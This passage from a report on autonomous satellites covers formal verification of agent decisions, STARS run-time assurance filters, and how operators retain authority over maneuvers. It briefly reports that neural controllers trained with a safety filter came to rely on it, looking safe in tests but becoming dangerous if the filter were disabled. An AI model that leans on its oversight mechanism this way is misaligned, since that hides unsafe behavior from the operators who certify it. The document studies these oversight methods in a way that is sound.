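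None of the four methods was sufficient alone, because ANTS needed predictions for individual spacecraft and for the whole swarm, along with a record of goals that would change during the mission. No method could determine whether the spacecraft had met their goals or how they should form new ones. The researchers proposed combining the memory of X-Machines with the priorities and probabilities of WSCCS. Their comparison gives good reasons for combining methods, but it is a qualitative judgment based on partial descriptions and doesn't measure how many errors each method would catch.

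### Proving what a satellite will decide

Lincoln, Veres and colleagues at Southampton and Liverpool simplified the problem by separating a satellite's decisions from its physical motion. Their paper *Agent Control of Cooperating Satellites* describes satellites controlled by rational agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Engineers wrote the plans, so these agents are neither learned policies nor language models.

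The agent sits above ordinary control software that fires the thrusters. A program between the two turns measurements into facts the agent can use, for example by using a fuel-pressure reading to detect that a thruster is broken. The agent can also request a calculation of the effects of an action before taking it.

Lincoln and colleagues simulated four such satellites among the asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit. The satellites negotiated over which asteroid each would examine, flew there and corrected thruster faults. When one needed another type of sensor, it summoned the nearest satellite that had one. The simulation assumed completely reliable communication, although in the full scenario asteroids would block some signals.

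Simulation shows only what happened in the cases tried. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, therefore developed a way to check an agent's decisions exhaustively, and applied it to rescue robots, satellites and a car's cruise control. A conventional safety requirement is

□ ¬bad

meaning that nothing bad ever happens (□ stands for "at every future moment" and ¬ for "not"). They replace it with

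□ B ¬bad

where B stands for "the agent believes that". The agent must never believe that something bad is happening.

They first work out what information could reach the agent from outside. The model checker then tries every combination of these inputs, so ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 possibilities at each step. It runs the agent's actual program, repeatedly backing up to try another path. This is slower than checking a simplified model of the program, but it avoids errors in translating the program into a model.

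A successful check proves that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, whatever information it receives. It can also prove that the agent keeps pursuing its goals. For example, if the rescue robot believes it has found a trapped person, it must eventually believe the person is free or intend to free them. A similar requirement for a satellite could be that once it has claimed a conjunction, it must eventually believe the conjunction is resolved or intend to maneuver.

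The proof doesn't cover what happens in orbit. Dennis and colleagues assume that separate analysis has shown what the control system's actions do, and they don't require the agent's beliefs to be true. DART's software had the distance to its target wrong, so the spacecraft could have met the requirement about beliefs even as it hit the target.

Checking agents separately also takes far less work. For ten agents with three states each, it means checking 30 states instead of 59,049 combinations of states. The researchers then combine the results by logical deduction, using assumptions about how each agent's surroundings behave.

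In the altitude example, this last step would fail. Each satellite resolves the conflict if the other stays where it is, but neither assumption is true when both move at once. Similarly, a proof that assumes one satellite will receive the other's claim to a conjunction doesn't apply when the claim gets lost. Engineers can find such gaps within one constellation because they have both satellites' programs. Two competing operators would each have only their own proof unless they shared the assumptions behind their proofs.

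Fisher, Dennis and Webster say in *Verifying autonomous systems* that methods for certifying autonomous systems are urgently needed. Proofs about a system's decisions would suit a regulator that wants to know whether the software would make the same choice as a human operator with the same information. The regulator would still need separate evidence that the information is accurate.

### A filter between the learned controller and the thrusters

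A neural network has no list of beliefs for a model checker to examine. Engineers can verify its behavior directly only in some simple cases. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case from STARS, a three-year program of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The team and researchers at Stanford proved that a network steering a spacecraft in two dimensions would always dock it with its target, without going too fast, from any starting point within a limited region. According to the paper, current methods work only for networks with few inputs and actions and for fairly simple motion.

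STARS therefore relied mainly on run-time assurance, which checks each action just before the spacecraft carries it out. A neural network trained by trial and error proposes a thrust or rotation, and a filter written by engineers changes it if it is unsafe. The filter doesn't depend on how the network chose the action, and it could check commands from a person in the same way.

The simplest kind of filter switches between controllers. It predicts where the proposed action would lead, and if the path would break a limit, a verified backup controller takes over. Safe mode, in which a spacecraft with a fault charges its batteries and tries to contact the ground, is a basic version of this. A more refined filter looks for the safe command closest to the one the network wanted:

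minimize (u − u₀)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −a × h

Here u₀ is the network's command, u is the command the filter sends, h is the margin left before the limit, and dh/dt is the rate at which that margin changes. The constant a sets how quickly the spacecraft may use up its margin.

For example, a spacecraft has to stay 50 meters from its neighbor and is now 60 meters away, so h is 10 meters. If a is 0.01 per second, the gap may shrink by at most 10 centimeters per second. If the network asks to approach a stationary neighbor at 50, the filter allows 10. At 51 meters it would allow only 1. (A real filter also has to account for the time the thrusters need to slow the spacecraft down.)

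The STARS filter handled 14 limits at once. Besides preventing collisions, it kept sensors from pointing at the Sun and protected the battery charge. Another limit required that a spacecraft drift without hitting anything if its thrusters failed. The filter enforced most limits by using a formula to adjust commands, but it switched to a backup for limits that don't fit the formula, such as total fuel use.

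The results are encouraging but come from simulations and laboratories. In one laboratory, drones moved as satellites would in orbit, and the network and filter together kept them on task and within limits despite disturbances. On processors suitable for space, the networks and most versions of the filter ran in well under 2 milliseconds, fast enough for a control system that acts ten times a second.

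Networks trained with the filter running came to depend on it in risky situations unless their reward included a penalty each time it intervened. A network that depends on the filter may look safe in tests but be dangerous if someone switches the filter off or loosens a limit.

### A neighbor without the filter

The guarantee depends on how other satellites behave. In the example with a 10-meter margin, two satellites that both run the filter could split the permitted closing speed, with each approaching at no more than 5 centimeters per second.

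Now the neighbor belongs to someone else, runs no filter and approaches at 50 centimeters per second. The first satellite must retreat at 40 centimeters per second to satisfy the formula. If it can manage only 30, the margin shrinks by 20 centimeters every second and reaches zero after 50 seconds. The filter is working correctly, but no available command can keep the satellites far enough apart.

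In the STARS inspection scenarios, the satellites examined an object that might tumble but didn't maneuver to avoid them. Another part of the program came closer to the problem of separate goals. In it, a learning agent estimated in real time how an evading agent would react, and herded it toward a chosen place more successfully than a baseline method did. Such an estimate can help a satellite plan, but it doesn't limit what the other satellite will do next.

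Most conjunctions are also too fast for a filter that reacts at the last moment. If two satellites approach each other at 10 kilometers per second, a filter that checks ten times a second will find them a kilometer closer at each check. The filter would have to check planned maneuvers hours ahead, using whatever the other operator has disclosed.

Operators can do this with different software, but it would help if each promised to limit its unannounced maneuvers. If an operator promises not to change its satellite's speed by more than 1 centimeter per second without notice, the satellite can be at most about 1.3 kilometers from its announced position after 12 hours, by the earlier approximation for a small push along the orbit. A neighbor's filter can add that distance to its safety margin. The guarantee then holds as long as the operator keeps the promise, which outsiders can check by tracking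 the satellite, without seeing its code.

### Who may authorize a maneuver

Neither a proof nor a filter settles whether the software should be allowed to move the satellite without approval. SpaceX argues that waiting for approval can be dangerous, citing the late-2025 encounter in which Starlink's engineered software had five hours to respond and responded in less than one hour.

The example supports acting quickly but doesn't show that a person would have been too slow. By the same approximation, shifting a satellite by 1 kilometer requires a velocity change of about 2.3 centimeters per second four hours ahead, or 3.1 three hours ahead. Waiting an extra hour for approval would have required a somewhat larger maneuver, which is a serious problem only if the thrusters are weak or the satellite is about to lose contact with the ground. The argument for acting without approval is stronger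 when there is less notice or nobody is on duty.

Human staff could probably keep up with approving every maneuver, even for a large constellation. Starlink's satellites made about 1,140 maneuvers a day in the six months to May 2026. If each approval took five minutes, a dozen people working eight-hour shifts could handle them. But nearly all the requests would be routine, and staff might soon approve them without looking closely. People can also miss a message, as SpaceX's staff did before ESA moved its Aeolus satellite.

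Oktenli argues that software should not order a maneuver every time the collision probability exceeds a threshold, because that estimate alone does not determine the right response. Two conjunctions with the same probability may call for different responses if one involves a crewed spacecraft, outdated data or a satellite that is almost out of fuel. He therefore wants operators to separate three questions: what the evidence shows, which response is best, and whether the software is allowed to carry it out.

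Oktenli would let software make small, reversible corrections within preset limits, and agrees that requiring a person to approve every maneuver could itself be dangerous. Larger maneuvers, or those made when the other satellite's intentions are unclear, should require better evidence, coordination with the other operator or a person's approval.

Oktenli disagrees with SpaceX most sharply about situations where time is short and the data are poor. He argues that software should then have less freedom to act. By his criteria, the other satellite's unpredictability in the late-2025 encounter should have reduced the authority of Starlink's software just when SpaceX considers speed essential.

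The two positions are compatible if the operator has already approved a specific response for such cases. Oktenli would allow the safest response authorized in advance for poor data, which could be a small avoidance maneuver. The operator would have to decide beforehand how large the maneuver may be and what to do if the other satellite moves again. The operator would also have to compare the maneuver with doing nothing, since a satellite that waits for better data may pass its commitment point.

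### Ways to keep control

Operators can supervise autonomous satellites without approving each maneuver, but the methods differ in speed, in how predictable they make the satellite to its neighbors, and in how clearly they show who is responsible.

| Method | Speed | Predictability for other operators | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved limits | Immediate within the limits, slower beyond them | Good if the operator publishes the limits | The person who set the limits answers for them |
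| Kill switch | Depends on a person and a working radio link | Good once the satellite only coasts | Clear who used it, less clear who should have |
| Goal-level commands | Immediate | Poor, since many maneuvers can serve the same goal | Weak unless the software records its reasons |
| Audit after the fact | No delay | Little in the encounter itself, possibly more over time | Good if the records are complete |

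The STARS team built a prototype control screen that combines several of these methods. An operator can change the filter's limits, rank them by importance or turn some of them off. This gives the operator precise control, but any safety guarantee then depends on the current settings. Hobbs and colleagues did not test how well operators work with the screen, leaving that to a later study.

The screen also lets an operator choose among networks trained for different priorities, such as one that saves fuel and one that works faster. The team had hoped to let operators adjust the balance between goals during a mission, but the method wasn't mature enough to include. Such goal-level commands suit a distant swarm like ANTS, where detailed instructions would arrive too late. Used alone, they are risky near other operators' satellites, because those operators can't predict from a command to finish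 quickly where the satellite will go.

A kill switch is less useful in orbit than on a factory floor, because a satellite that stops making decisions keeps moving. If it is already on a collision course, switching off its software removes the best chance of avoiding the collision. Switching off avoidance across a whole constellation would leave thousands of satellites without that protection. A safer override would replace the software's plan with a prepared maneuver or hand control to a person. The STARS design lets a supervisor override the network with scripted commands, which DART's staff could not do. Turning off the automation on a single satellite can still help. SpaceX did this at OneWeb's request in 2021, which made its satellite easier to predict.

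Audit adds no delay but, like the shared record designed for Starling, it comes too late to prevent a collision. The record has to show why a satellite moved as well as when. Oktenli proposes that each warning include the age of its data, the model version and the main assumptions behind the estimate. An investigator could then tell whether the software exceeded its authority or stayed within its limits but acted on bad information. Rational agents could also record the beliefs and goals behind each choice, and the STARS screen includes a timeline of when and why the filter intervened. A neural network does not provide a comparable explanation for its commands.

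All four methods apply to one operator's satellites, so other operators benefit only from what that operator discloses. Oktenli suggests that operators agree on common terms for saying who has accepted responsibility for a maneuver, for what period, and when that arrangement expires. For example, a satellite's software could then treat another operator's promise to maneuver as valid until 18:00, and request new instructions from its own operator if the conjunction is still unresolved at 17:00.
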